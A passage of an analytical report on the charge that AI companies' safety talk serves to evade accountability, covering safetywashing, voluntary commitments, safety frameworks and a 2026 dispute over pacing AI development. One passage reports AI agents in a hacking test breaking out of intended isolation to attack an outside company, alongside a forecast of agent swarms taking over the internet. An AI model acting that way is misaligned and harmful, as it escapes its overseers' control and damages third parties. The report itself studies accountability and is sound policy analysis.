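# AI companies' safety claims: the charge that they serve to evade accountability, and how to test it

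## Where the accusation comes from and what companies publish about safety

The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, write a great deal about safety. They describe harms their products might cause, from help with biological weapons to loss of human control over AI systems, and how they plan to address them. Critics charge that this talk mainly serves the companies by winning them trust, customers and favourable rules while they remain free of outside control. Defenders usually reply that the dangers are real, and that a company that describes them publicly and makes promises about them gives outsiders more to hold it to than one that stays silent.

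Critics made this charge against other industries first, and much of what is strong or weak in it comes from there.

### From greenwashing to safetywashing

The environmentalist Jay Westerveld coined "greenwashing" in a 1986 essay, as Scientific American's *Corporations Should Mean What They Say on Sustainability* recounts. The essay criticized hotel-room notices that ask guests to reuse their towels for the planet's sake. Oh's *Scrubbing out the greenwash* traces the criticism to a resort in Fiji that saved on laundry while expanding with little regard for its surroundings.

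The word soon covered any company that tries to look more responsible than it is. *Chevron, Greenwashing, and the Myth of 'Green Oil Companies'*, by the law professors Cherry and Sneirson (2012), examines a campaign that Chevron launched in 2010, some months after BP's spill in the Gulf of Mexico. Each advertisement stated a popular demand, such as that oil companies should develop renewable energy or support the communities around them, and said that Chevron agreed. The paper reviews where misled customers or investors might seek help: false advertising law, securities fraud law, third-party certificates and private watchdogs. The legal remedies work best against statements specific enough to be proved false, so they are less useful against one as vague as "we agree".

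The term "ethics washing" appeared in 2018, when technology companies and governments were drafting ethical principles for AI. Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, credits it to Chris Marsden, at a conference in Cambridge that May. Westerveld had objected to a misleading appearance, whereas Wagner objected that policymakers who could not agree on a law, or did not want one, substituted "ethics" as the softer option, which then served as industry self-regulation.

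Wagner's corporate example is a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team who, on a conference panel, kept stressing how ethically the company behaved and blamed the British government for a scandal in which the company had obtained the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis. This is one person's remark as Wagner understood it, so it is weak evidence about the company as a whole. It does illustrate the mechanism well, because the speaker answered a legal question by talking about the company's character.

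Wagner also criticized governments. The European Commission had proposed AI ethics guidelines based on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and he asked why it did not simply apply the Charter. If a right becomes a guideline, a person harmed by a violation cannot go to court over it. The Commission threatened stricter rules but did not say when they would come, so in practice the guidelines would become binding only after companies had breached them often and publicly.

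He then offered a minimum standard for telling serious ("thick") frameworks from thin ones:

- The company involves the people affected, early and regularly.
- An independent outside body has a means of oversight.
- The company explains how and why it reached its decisions.
- It keeps a stable list of standards and can justify the choice.
- Ethics does not stand in for fundamental or human rights.
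- The company states how its commitments relate to existing law, and what happens when the two conflict.

Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, accepted that ethics washing was on the rise but warned that critics who had seen enough sham ethics boards were starting to dismiss moral philosophy itself as a façade or ivory-tower talk. She called this "ethics bashing" and argued that ethics is a way of inquiring into policies, including the policy of letting companies regulate themselves. Critics of safety claims can easily make the same mistake. If they catch one company presenting a product as safety work, they learn something about that company but rather little about whether safety research is worth doing.

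The best-known account of the third word is *Safetywashing*, a 2022 post on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in the risks of advanced AI. The post opens with a two-acre butterfly preserve that Chevron owns in southern California. It says Chevron spends little on upkeep and many millions on television advertisements about the preserve. A footnote attributes these figures to a book clearly hostile to Chevron and warns that they may mislead, but confirms that the preserve and the advertisements exist. The post's AI example is a new company that planned to train models to operate every software interface in the world and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". The post states a suspicion that the project did more harm than good, but says this is based only on the company's website. One reader replied that people in AI ethics were already using the word in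 2018, so the post probably popularized the word rather than coined it.

The post is useful because it concedes near the start that greenwashing often does some real environmental good. Its example is the towel notice that provoked Westerveld, since reusing towels does save water. The post suggests that hotels would probably care less about water if water were cheaper, and that Chevron would probably care less about butterflies if environmental regulation cost it less.

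A claim can therefore be true and still count as washing, because the complaint is about proportion or motive. The hotel chose a green measure that saved it money and let guests take it as a sign of how it handled everything else. An AI company can do the same without saying anything false. It can choose a definition of safety that suits its products, use the word for polite and unbiased answers when its listeners are thinking of catastrophes, or show journalists a safety team that has no power over releases. In this report, "safetywashing" means presenting work or conduct as progress on safety when it does little for safety in particular. A later study of benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, tried to measure safetywashing in this sense.

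### What companies publish, and who checks it

OpenAI, at least, writes about safety far more often than ethics. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, counted terms in 424 articles from OpenAI's website, covering December 2015 to July 2025. Some form of "ethics" occurs in 16 of them, and 11 of those use it once. The articles from 2024 contain "safe" and related words 687 times, "risk" 386 times and "ethics" 7 times.

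Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI absorbed ethics into safety, and that this amounts to significant ethics washing. Their word counts do not fully support this. Before 2024, "ethics" never appeared more than twice in a year, so there was little to absorb. The figures are also raw totals, which rise whenever a company posts more. Counts can also mislead when a word has a technical meaning. "Policy" peaks at 143 uses in 2017, mostly because OpenAI then worked on a branch of machine learning in which a "policy" is the rule a program uses to pick its next action. Word counts show the language OpenAI uses to make its public case, but other evidence is needed to show whether anyone did the work.

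*AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (2026) traces all such washing to companies knowing things that outsiders cannot easily verify. One of its examples is a firm that publishes an AI ethics pledge but has no policy, board or audits behind it. Claims about AI seem harder to check than claims about pollution, because a chemist can sample a river downstream of a refinery, whereas an unreleased model sits on the company's own servers. For each kind of statement, it therefore matters who wrote it and whether anyone else can check the evidence behind it.

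**Mission statements** are the broadest statements companies publish about safety. OpenAI's is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches or beats people at most valuable work, benefits all of humanity. Founders and directors write mission statements, and outsiders can hardly check them because almost no conduct would plainly break them. A commitment is a narrower public statement that a company will or will not do something, specific enough that an outsider could in principle tell if the company broke it.

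**Voluntary commitments to governments** come closer to that. In July 2023 the White House announced commitments from seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), and eight more joined that September. The companies promised to have insiders and outsiders test major new models before release, to share information about risks with governments and one another, and to guard their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. They also promised to let outsiders report flaws, develop ways to mark AI-made images and sound, publish what their models can and cannot do, and research AI's harms to society. The White House appointed no inspector and set no penalty. The companies meant the pledge to last until regulation covered much the same issues. A defender can read that as an admission that law should follow, while a critic can see it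 as a reason nobody hurried to regulate.

The second set came from a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed, and four more signed later. They agreed to define the point at which a severe risk from a model would become intolerable, to explain how they would stay below it, and not to develop or release a model if they could not. They also agreed to publish this before the next summit, in France in February 2025. Again, the signatories faced no penalty for missing the deadline.

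The documents called for in Seoul are **safety frameworks**, in which a company states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the twelve published by December 2025. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, proposed such documents in 2023, so it is not neutral on whether they are worth having.

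Most frameworks set thresholds, which are levels of a measured capability or behaviour at which the company must add a safeguard or stop. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. OpenAI commits not to release such a model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. METR finds thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, conditions for holding back a release in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. All twelve provide for their own revision. These tallies show only whether a topic appears, so a loose intention can count the same as a strict rule.

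Companies write their own safety frameworks and mostly judge for themselves whether they have followed them. The law has begun to change this. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, which makes a company's own promises legally binding. Signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that their model has not yet reached.

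A **system card** (some companies say model card) is the report a company publishes with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards. In it, the company applies its framework to that particular model. OpenAI reported, for instance, that its o1-preview model had reached the "medium" risk level because it could help experts plan the production of known biological threats. Anthropic ran trials to measure how much Claude 3.7 Sonnet helped novices. Findings like these are specific and sometimes unflattering, which counts in the companies' favour. But the company chooses and runs most of the tests and writes up the results. Outside testers contribute to some cards, with whatever access the company grants.

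**Executives' essays and testimony** come last. An essay such as *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman published in 2023, gets no outside review, and the company can change the page afterwards. Wilfley and colleagues found that OpenAI first filed it under "Safety & Alignment" and later only under "Safety". The change is trivial, but they could see it only because the Internet Archive keeps old copies of web pages. Testimony to a legislature carries more risk for the speaker, since knowingly lying to the United States Congress is a crime, but a prosecutor could not easily show that a forecast or an expression of concern was a lie. Wilfley and colleagues, drawing partly on the journalist Karen Hao's book about OpenAI, argue that the company's executives have drawn attention away from more immediate problems, such as lost jobs, by dwelling on catastrophes.

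### Danger, sincerity and control

That last argument, like many in this debate, involves three separate questions: whether the danger is real, whether the speaker believes what he says about it, and whether saying it helps the company escape outside control.

In *What's wrong with AI ethics narratives*, Tafani argues that the technology giants have replaced costly problems of structural injustice with "science fiction", that this is a pretence for the sake of power, and that the companies use it to evade democratic control and legal regulation. Each of these claims may be right, but they need separate arguments because any one of them could be true and the others false.

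An executive might talk about advanced AI helping someone build a weapon only because it makes his product sound powerful, even if the danger is real. Likewise, the strength of the case for renewable energy did not depend on whether Chevron meant what its advertisements said. A real danger also doesn't show that the company's response to it is adequate. People can cite the danger as a reason to leave matters to the experts who built the system, or equally as a reason for a government to step in.

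Sincerity doesn't settle much either. People sincerely fear things that turn out not to exist. They can also sincerely believe that their own company will behave better than any regulator could make it, and delay a law because of that belief. The DeepMind employee on Wagner's panel may well have meant everything she said, but it gave the patients no remedy. ACT Wiki's *Ethics washing*, a reference page for corporate treasurers, allows for this case in its definition, which says the overstatement may have the "effect - or intention" of delaying effective law. Conversely, a company that published a framework purely for good press would still have to comply with it under California law, if that law covers the company.

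Finally, even if a critic proves that a company's safety talk has kept regulators away, the danger might still be real. If it is, the critic's case is at its most serious, because a company that nobody can overrule would have a dangerous technology. Critics who dismiss the danger give up one of the better reasons for wanting outside control.

The three questions also call for different evidence. Experiments and incidents are evidence about the danger. Outsiders mostly cannot observe sincerity and have to infer it from what a company gave up when it could have kept it. Control has the most public evidence, in statutes, company charters and lobbying records. It is arguably the question to press hardest, because a company under effective control does not need to be sincere. But a law does not prove control, because an industry can obtain or shape rules that serve its established firms (regulatory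 capture).

Someone testing the charge should first settle which version of it is in dispute. They should then read what the company's documents commit it to, check what it did when a rule stood in the way of a release, and see how it revised or dropped its commitments. Next, they should look at what its safety research measures and what it lobbied for. Finally, they should check who can overrule the company, which bears most directly on control, and what it has given up, which bears most directly on sincerity.

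## Decide which accusation is being tested

People who say that AI companies use safety to escape accountability make at least five different accusations, often in the same article. The accusations are that warnings of danger advertise the product, that talk of extinction draws attention from harms happening now, that safety rules keep smaller rivals out, that the aim of benefiting humanity is an excuse for a few firms to gather power, and that promises of good behaviour reduce public pressure for a law. Proof that the executives mean what they say would weaken the accusations about advertising, distraction and rivals, but would do little to weaken those about power and law, which could be true even if the executives are sincere.

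All five came up in an argument that began in September 2026.

### The dispute over "We Must Pace the Frontier"

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay asking the industry to slow down for two reasons. First, AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, which he said had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. Second, in July, during a test of hacking skills at OpenAI, a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026), summarising METR's reconstruction, reports that OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another, and that around 700 of them joined the attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could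 take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) fairly objects that he never explained how he arrived at this forecast.

Dario Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside testers standing access to their offices and systems (embedded evaluators). Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law made that difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He did not ask anyone to stop training models, and Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI within a day, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right".

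David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, answered the next day in a post on X, which Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) quotes at length. He told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, since, he said, they had a duopoly on the most capable models and needed no one's permission. He accused them of wanting antitrust law suspended so they could form a cartel, and an approval process that would override product liability. If they did not slow down, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* reports that Trump called the fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them.

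Sacks was proposing a test, and he was right that a company needs nobody's permission to slow its own work. But he also wrote that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence is for the two companies to agree not to build it, and antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. The law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* that a court could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation, and that existing exemptions give only partial protection. So Amodei's request for legal cover had some basis, even if he also had other motives.

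A company's refusal to slow down does not by itself prove that its fear is fake. A company that expects its rivals to carry on may think that stopping would only remove a careful competitor. People who share the fear disagree about whether such a company should stop. The blogger Scott Alexander supports a global pause but opposes pressing worried companies to stop on their own. Another blogger, Zvi Mowshowitz, replied in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. Five months before Sacks asked a similar question, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts asked in *An easy coordination problem?* (2026) what exactly prevents a handful of leaders from coordinating when they themselves call the danger huge and imminent.

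In a November post, reproduced in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks. By Sacks's test, the delay should count in Anthropic's favor, but it is hard to say how much because outsiders never saw the original schedule.

### Danger as advertising

Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, put this version most bluntly, writing that Anthropic already has a marketing department, called "existential risk". Goble (2026), in *AI Guardrails Aren't Just About Safety. They're About Who Gets to Decide*, reports that the investor Michael Burry dismissed the warnings as "hype and puffery". The reasoning is that anyone who warns that a model could take over the internet is also claiming that it is extraordinarily capable. Buyers who would discount an ordinary boast may believe this one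 because it sounds like a reluctant admission.

Investors were an obvious audience. Anthropic had confidentially submitted a draft filing for a public offering, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the financial data firm PitchBook, told the Associated Press that the calls for caution seemed meant to win favour with investors before the offerings and the midterm elections. In the same interview, which appears in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, he also gave a better version of the charge. If AI is dangerous, the company that looks most careful with it becomes the safest bet for investors and suppliers, so the warning promotes both the technology and the company's caution.

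Much of the evidence for this accusation is the timing of the warnings, which is weak evidence. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, reports that Amodei told a Senate committee in 2023 that people could misuse AI "on a grand scale". That was three years before the offering. These companies also raise money so often that almost any warning will fall close to a funding round.

The share price doesn't settle it either. Hot Air reported that Anthropic had gone public by the start of December at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, so the warnings evidently did not scare investors away. But in September The New Indian Express had reported expectations of more than $2 trillion, and nobody could tell from those two figures how much the warnings raised or lowered the valuation.

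Some evidence counts against the charge that warnings about AI's dangers are marketing. Mowshowitz, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, cites a poll in which nearly eight in ten Americans favoured slowing or stopping AI development. Warnings that make the public want less AI would be poor advertising, although the businesses that buy AI may react differently from voters. He also says that the companies discourage current staff from talking about extinction, mostly through workplace culture and sometimes by withholding permission, especially at Anthropic. He thinks a company that used the danger as marketing would not do this. That inference seems too quick, because such a company would still want to choose who delivered the message.

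Critics also attribute conflicting motives to AI companies' leaders. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* mentions the theory that the leaders want to limit the pace of frontier development to slow their own enormous capital spending. On the advertising theory, the warnings help them raise more capital to spend. If both motives would explain the same warning, the warning is poor evidence for either.

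### Extinction and present harms

Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that people were again discussing existential risk while giving less priority to present dangers. Her example was military technology, where AI systems "are already used to kill people". The same report lists data centres' effects on the environment, mass surveillance and hacking incidents as subjects Silicon Valley is less comfortable with. Tafani similarly complains that "science fiction" displaces structural injustice.

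This version is most persuasive when it concerns legislators' time. If a legislature passes only one AI bill in a session and that bill deals with catastrophes, legislation on surveillance has to wait. Shoker calls the present dangers "safety-critical", so she objects to the order of priorities.

Her charge fits hacking badly, because Amodei built his essay around a hacking incident and said that similar but less severe ones had happened at Anthropic. It fits military use and surveillance better.

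Polling gives little sign that worry about extinction crowds out other worries. Mowshowitz quotes figures from the pollster David Shor in which 80% of voters thought it likely that AI would cause widespread job losses within ten years, and 64% thought it likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. If both answers come from the same sample, at least 44% of voters hold both worries. But Shoker's charge depends much more on how lawmakers spend their time, and a poll of voters is weak evidence of that.

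A subtler version of the accusation doesn't involve extinction. *Safety Theater in Anthropomorphic AI* (Maeda and Buening, 2026) discusses chatbots that companies design to seem human, and the harm to users who become attached to them. It argues that when companies use the language of safety, they treat this harm as a malfunction or a user's mistake that they can fix with technical adjustments and disclosures. Maeda and Buening think the human-like features both cause the attachment and earn the money, so the harm comes from the product working as intended. They want outside monitoring and limits on the incentive to extract value from users. Their argument is conceptual and would need evidence from particular products, but it shows how a company could distract people who complain about a harm by doing safety work on that same harm.

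### Rules that keep rivals out

The economist George Stigler offered an answer to Trump's question in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), which argued that an industry, as a rule, acquires its regulation and benefits from it. A government can stop other people from competing with established firms, which the firms cannot lawfully do themselves. A few firms also have a great deal at stake in each rule, while the cost to any one member of the public is small, so the firms lobby harder and follow rulemaking more closely. The standard American example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which in forty years never approved a new major airline.

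Il Foglio applies two later refinements of the theory to Amodei's essay. The first is raising rivals' costs, in which a company profits from a rule that costs it money because the rule costs its competitors more. Anthropic would adopt embedded evaluators on its own and ask governments to require them of other frontier companies. If governments did, the burden could become an advantage. The second is Bruce Yandle's "Bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported bans on Sunday liquor sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers welcomed the bans because they could sell illegally on Sundays without competition. Il Foglio says that in AI the same person plays both roles.

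The cost argument works best for audits. Suppose, for illustration, that an audit costs $20 million a year. That would be 0.1% of revenue for a company that brings in $20 billion and half for one that brings in $40 million. Liability works differently, because what a company owes depends on the damage its products do. Erick Erickson makes this contrast in a Townhall column and observes that Amodei's essay asks for audits and leaves out product liability. He adds that Anthropic's own model, Claude, wrote nearly all of the column at his request. This neither weakens nor strengthens the argument, because the fact that a chatbot wrote a case on request isn't evidence against its maker.

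The companies have substantial commercial interests to protect. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* quotes Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, who thinks many of the safety views are "very genuinely held" but sees a commercial conflict of interest. The article also cites a Mozilla estimate that models anyone can download and run trailed the leading closed American models by little more than four months. Rolfes expects the biggest companies to shut competitors out of the sector and use safety "as the reason".

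Amodei answered this charge in a post on X, saying that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones. He cites California's Senate Bill 53, whose main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. He also says that Anthropic would adjust the pace of only the very best models and leave alone those that are catching up.

That answers the audit illustration well, because a company with $40 million in revenue would pay nothing. It works less well for a company just below the threshold, which would begin to face the rules just as it was about to catch up with a leading firm. The leader has much more to fear from that rival than from a tiny startup. Limits on pace are harder for the critics to explain as a barrier to competitors. If they bind only the leader, the followers gain ground, but if they bind everyone near the front, they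 could preserve the existing ranking. So a critic has to check which companies a particular proposal would bind and can't infer its effect from the general theory.

The theory also has to explain who would run the regulator. According to Hot Air's summary, Amodei called in November for legislation that would let the government block a release, or even internal training. A company is unlikely to want that unless it trusts the regulator or expects to control it. Hot Air, a partisan site, asserts that Anthropic expects control, and says that people tied to the company would staff the whole system. The American Conservative reports more specifically that METR receives part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. These ties are a good reason to ask who appoints and pays the evaluators, but they are not yet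 evidence that anyone has distorted a finding.

### Alexander's reply

In October, Alexander (2026) called the claims about advertising, distraction and capture clearly false in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. He argued that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that the leaders held these views before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb".

For the first, he relies mainly on a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Most were academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72% wanted safety research to have more priority. He also cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who have both warned of catastrophe. They shared a Turing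 Award for their work on deep learning with Yann LeCun, who is not worried and runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

This is strong evidence that the companies did not invent the fear. Most of 1,580 conference authors are unlikely to belong to the circle of Anthropic's donors and friends to which some critics trace the safety movement. The evidence is weaker for the claim in Alexander's heading that unaffiliated experts are "just as concerned." To show that, he would need to compare them with company staff, but his figures combine the two groups. Worried researchers may also have been more likely to respond. Hinton is an awkward example of an outsider, since he worked at Google until he quit in 2023 to speak about the danger.

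A seller can benefit from a widely held fear it did not create, just as Chevron benefited from the public's existing liking for butterflies. The survey is therefore better evidence about whether the danger is real than about what a company gains by talking about it.

The argument from history is better, at least for Amodei. Alexander links to a 62-page discussion from October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, in which Amodei debated the risks of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on the subject. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, Amodei said on a podcast that he hoped competing organisations could cooperate on safety. That year he hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who outlined a coalition of AI labs that would eventually coordinate with an international body. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, could not see how this would help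 the company beat its competitors.

Anyone who says that Amodei made up his fears to sell shares in 2026 has to explain all of this. The coalition also closely resembles the second and third steps of his essay, so he was thinking about coordination before Anthropic had a lead to defend. But OpenAI would have been in that coalition too, and a person can hold a belief for years before it becomes profitable. Investors may even pick founders whose sincere beliefs happen to be good for business. Amodei's history also isn't evidence about other executives. Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing the manifestos of technology executives, believes that Amodei means what he says but does not believe the same of Altman or Musk.

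The argument that the plots would be dumb is the least convincing. It is strongest against the advertising story, because the warnings helped turn voters against the industry and prompted proposals far harsher than anything the companies wanted. Days after an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a warning in September, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for a cabinet-level agency to police AI, according to Erickson's column. But companies sometimes adopt bad strategies, and one that looks foolish to voters can look clever to shareholders. The argument is nearly circular when used against the capture story, since Stigler's point was that seeking regulation is often profitable.

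Together, Alexander's arguments make a pure conspiracy very unlikely, but they don't rule out mixed motives. A leader who has feared AI for over a decade may also prefer the rules that suit his company.

### Power that rests on good intentions

Karpf (2026) grants most of what Alexander set out to prove. He writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that he thinks Amodei has a conscience and is genuinely concerned, but he still objects because he thinks commercial ambition distorts good intentions in predictable ways. In his reading, every part of the plan benefits Anthropic, and Anthropic would revise any part that hindered it. He points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay going public.

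Karen Hao expressed a similar idea in the title of her book, *Empire of AI*. The Dossier's *AI Doomers Don't Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It* presents a partisan version. It accepts that most people who warn about AI are sincere, and says they believe only they can look after it responsibly.

Sincerity can make this problem worse. A cynic who wants money may stop when he has enough, or when the law makes the next step expensive. Someone who believes that the wrong people could end humanity with AI has a reason to stay ahead of them almost regardless of the consequences, and to distrust anyone who might get in the way. The phrase "benefiting humanity" describes an aim, but not who chose these people to pursue it or who could remove them.

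Amodei's account of Anthropic's strategy contains the reasoning that worries Karpf. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic shows that careful practices are possible and competition for staff and customers pushes other companies to copy them. Amodei says this works better for the leading company, and admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. So the strategy gives Anthropic a safety reason to do what its investors would want anyway. Amodei replies that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, a claim outsiders can check case by case.

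In his post on X, he also argues that AI tends to concentrate power for reasons unrelated to regulation, because whoever has the most computing power has the advantage. He thinks fair institutions can spread that power out again. A critic of concentrated power could agree with nearly all of this and still doubt that such institutions exist yet, or that Anthropic would have to obey them when it didn't want to.

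### Promises in place of a law

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and now runs an AI safety advocacy group. Alexander lists him among the experts whose fear is plainly independent of the companies, and reports his estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone as about 80%. Kokotajlo told the Associated Press that "all of this talk" was a way to "dissipate and redirect" the political will that had built up, when people could have used it to do something good. He thinks the danger is greater than the companies say, and he objects that they are wasting the chance to deal with it.

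Wagner had made the same complaint about ethics guidelines. In 2026 the substitute for a law was the embedded evaluator, which Amodei compared to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf answered that banks accept supervisors because the government requires them to and can impose heavy fines. Without that requirement and the threat of fines, he expects evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop the fraud at Enron.

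The texts support Kokotajlo and Karpf only in part. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei's argument that laws take time and that companies should therefore voluntarily set standards together, but "in parallel with the regulatory route". In the same essay, Amodei calls regulating all American frontier companies the most effective method of pacing, which is hard to reconcile with Karpf's claim that he wants the public to trust the industry to regulate itself. In November Amodei went further and outlined a federal law. Mowshowitz, who finds Anthropic's standards badly inadequate, notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei also opposes broad preemption, meaning a federal law that would override state AI laws.

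People who know the field well also disagree about what the companies have asked for. Conrad Stosz is a former head of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal agency that tests some AI models. He said that the companies were not calling for more oversight from the agency and were choosing their own evaluators. Amodei says that Anthropic has advocated a testing process there. Both could be right if Anthropic asked for testing but not for powers to act on the results. The proposals would show whether it asked for those powers too.

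The effect Kokotajlo describes is the hardest of the five to demonstrate, because it concerns a law that might have passed if the companies had kept quiet. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that followed in late September, advocated steps similar to the embedded evaluators. The accord looks like the substitution he feared, but Trump had already called the fear of AI a hoax, so he might well have refused a binding law whatever the companies promised. The evidence would be clearer if a legislator who was ready to vote for a bill gave a company's promise as the reason for dropping it.

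### What to look for

The table pairs each accusation with observations an outsider could make. No single observation would be decisive. One accusation can easily be true of a company when the others are false.

| Accusation | Would support it | Would count against it | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings advertise the product | Sales or investor material presents the danger as proof of ability, and the company plays it down when it threatens a sale | The company publishes specific findings that cost it customers, or holds back a profitable model because of them | Releases that a safety rule should have delayed; what the company gave up |
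| Talk of extinction distracts from present harms | The company campaigns on catastrophe while opposing rules on surveillance, military use or harm to users | The company backs binding rules on present harms that would cost it money | Lobbying on both kinds of bill; what its safety research measures |
| Safety rules shut out smaller rivals | The company seeks duties that cost small firms proportionally more, and resists exemptions or liability | The company supports rules that bind only the leaders and let followers catch up | The text of bills, and the changes the company asked for |
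| "Benefiting humanity" justifies gathering power | The company loosens its own limits or weakens outside control because it must stay ahead | Someone outside the company can block a release or remove its leaders, and has used that power against its wishes | Charters, statutes and contracts; revisions to commitments |
| Promises use up the will for a law | Officials give voluntary promises as a reason to delay or weaken a bill, and companies break the promises without penalty | The company helps to turn its own promises into enforceable law | The wording of commitments, the record of compliance, and testimony on bills |

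## Read what a safety document commits the company to

Several checks in that table depend on showing that a company broke a commitment. Companies mix commitments with forecasts and statements of values, often in the same paragraph, so readers have to read safety documents sentence by sentence.

A complete commitment answers seven questions:

1. Who must act?
2. What must they do, or not do?
3. What triggers the duty?
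4. By when must they act?
5. What evidence would show that they did, and can outsiders see it?
6. Who decides whether they have done enough?
7. Which clause lets the company out?

A promise that names no responsible officer can still bind the company as a whole. The gap is more serious when the company judges its own success without stating the standard it will use, because then nobody can show that it broke even a firmly worded promise.

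### One sentence from OpenAI

OpenAI's rule for models that reach its "High" threshold is a fair example because it is firmer than most. It begins "We do not deploy models that reach a High capability threshold", with no "may" or "aim to", and continues "until the associated risks that they pose are sufficiently minimized". The rule comes from version 2 of the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which OpenAI was still applying in August 2026.

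The table fills in the seven parts for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon. It relies mostly on other passages of the framework, as quoted by METR and in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025).

| Part | What OpenAI provides | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | "We", meaning OpenAI | An officer or team who answers for it |
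| What they must do | Hold the model back until the risks are "sufficiently minimized" | How much risk may remain, and whether use by OpenAI's own staff counts as deployment |
| Trigger | The model gives a novice "meaningful" help in creating a known biological threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | How much help is meaningful |
| Deadline | Before deployment | Nothing |
| Evidence | Reports on capabilities and safeguards for an internal Safety Advisory Group; for major releases, a public account of the tests and the reasons for release | A test result that would show the safeguards were not good enough |
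| Who decides | The group advises, OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and the board may reverse it | Anyone outside the company |
| Way out | Leadership may accept the remaining risk and may decide without the group; OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | A limit on the risk that leadership may accept |

The deadline is fully specified, and the trigger is stricter than it looks. OpenAI compares a model's help with what was available in 2021, so a model can't fall below the threshold merely because rival chatbots already give the same help.

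The serious gap in OpenAI's rule is the word "sufficiently". Suppose OpenAI releases a model at the High threshold and a tester gets past its safeguards the next day. OpenAI could answer that its leadership had judged the risk sufficiently minimized, and that an occasional successful attack was part of the risk it had accepted. An outsider could call that poor judgment but couldn't show that OpenAI had broken its rule. OpenAI would clearly break the rule, though, if it announced that a model had reached the threshold and then released it with no safeguards.

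OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced version 2, promised "stronger requirements" for what the phrase means in practice. An outside review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, tentatively found the new structure more sensible than the old one. But it objected that the sections on safeguards generally didn't specify a level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

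A version that outsiders could find broken might read as follows. The officer, the numbers and the dates are only illustrations.

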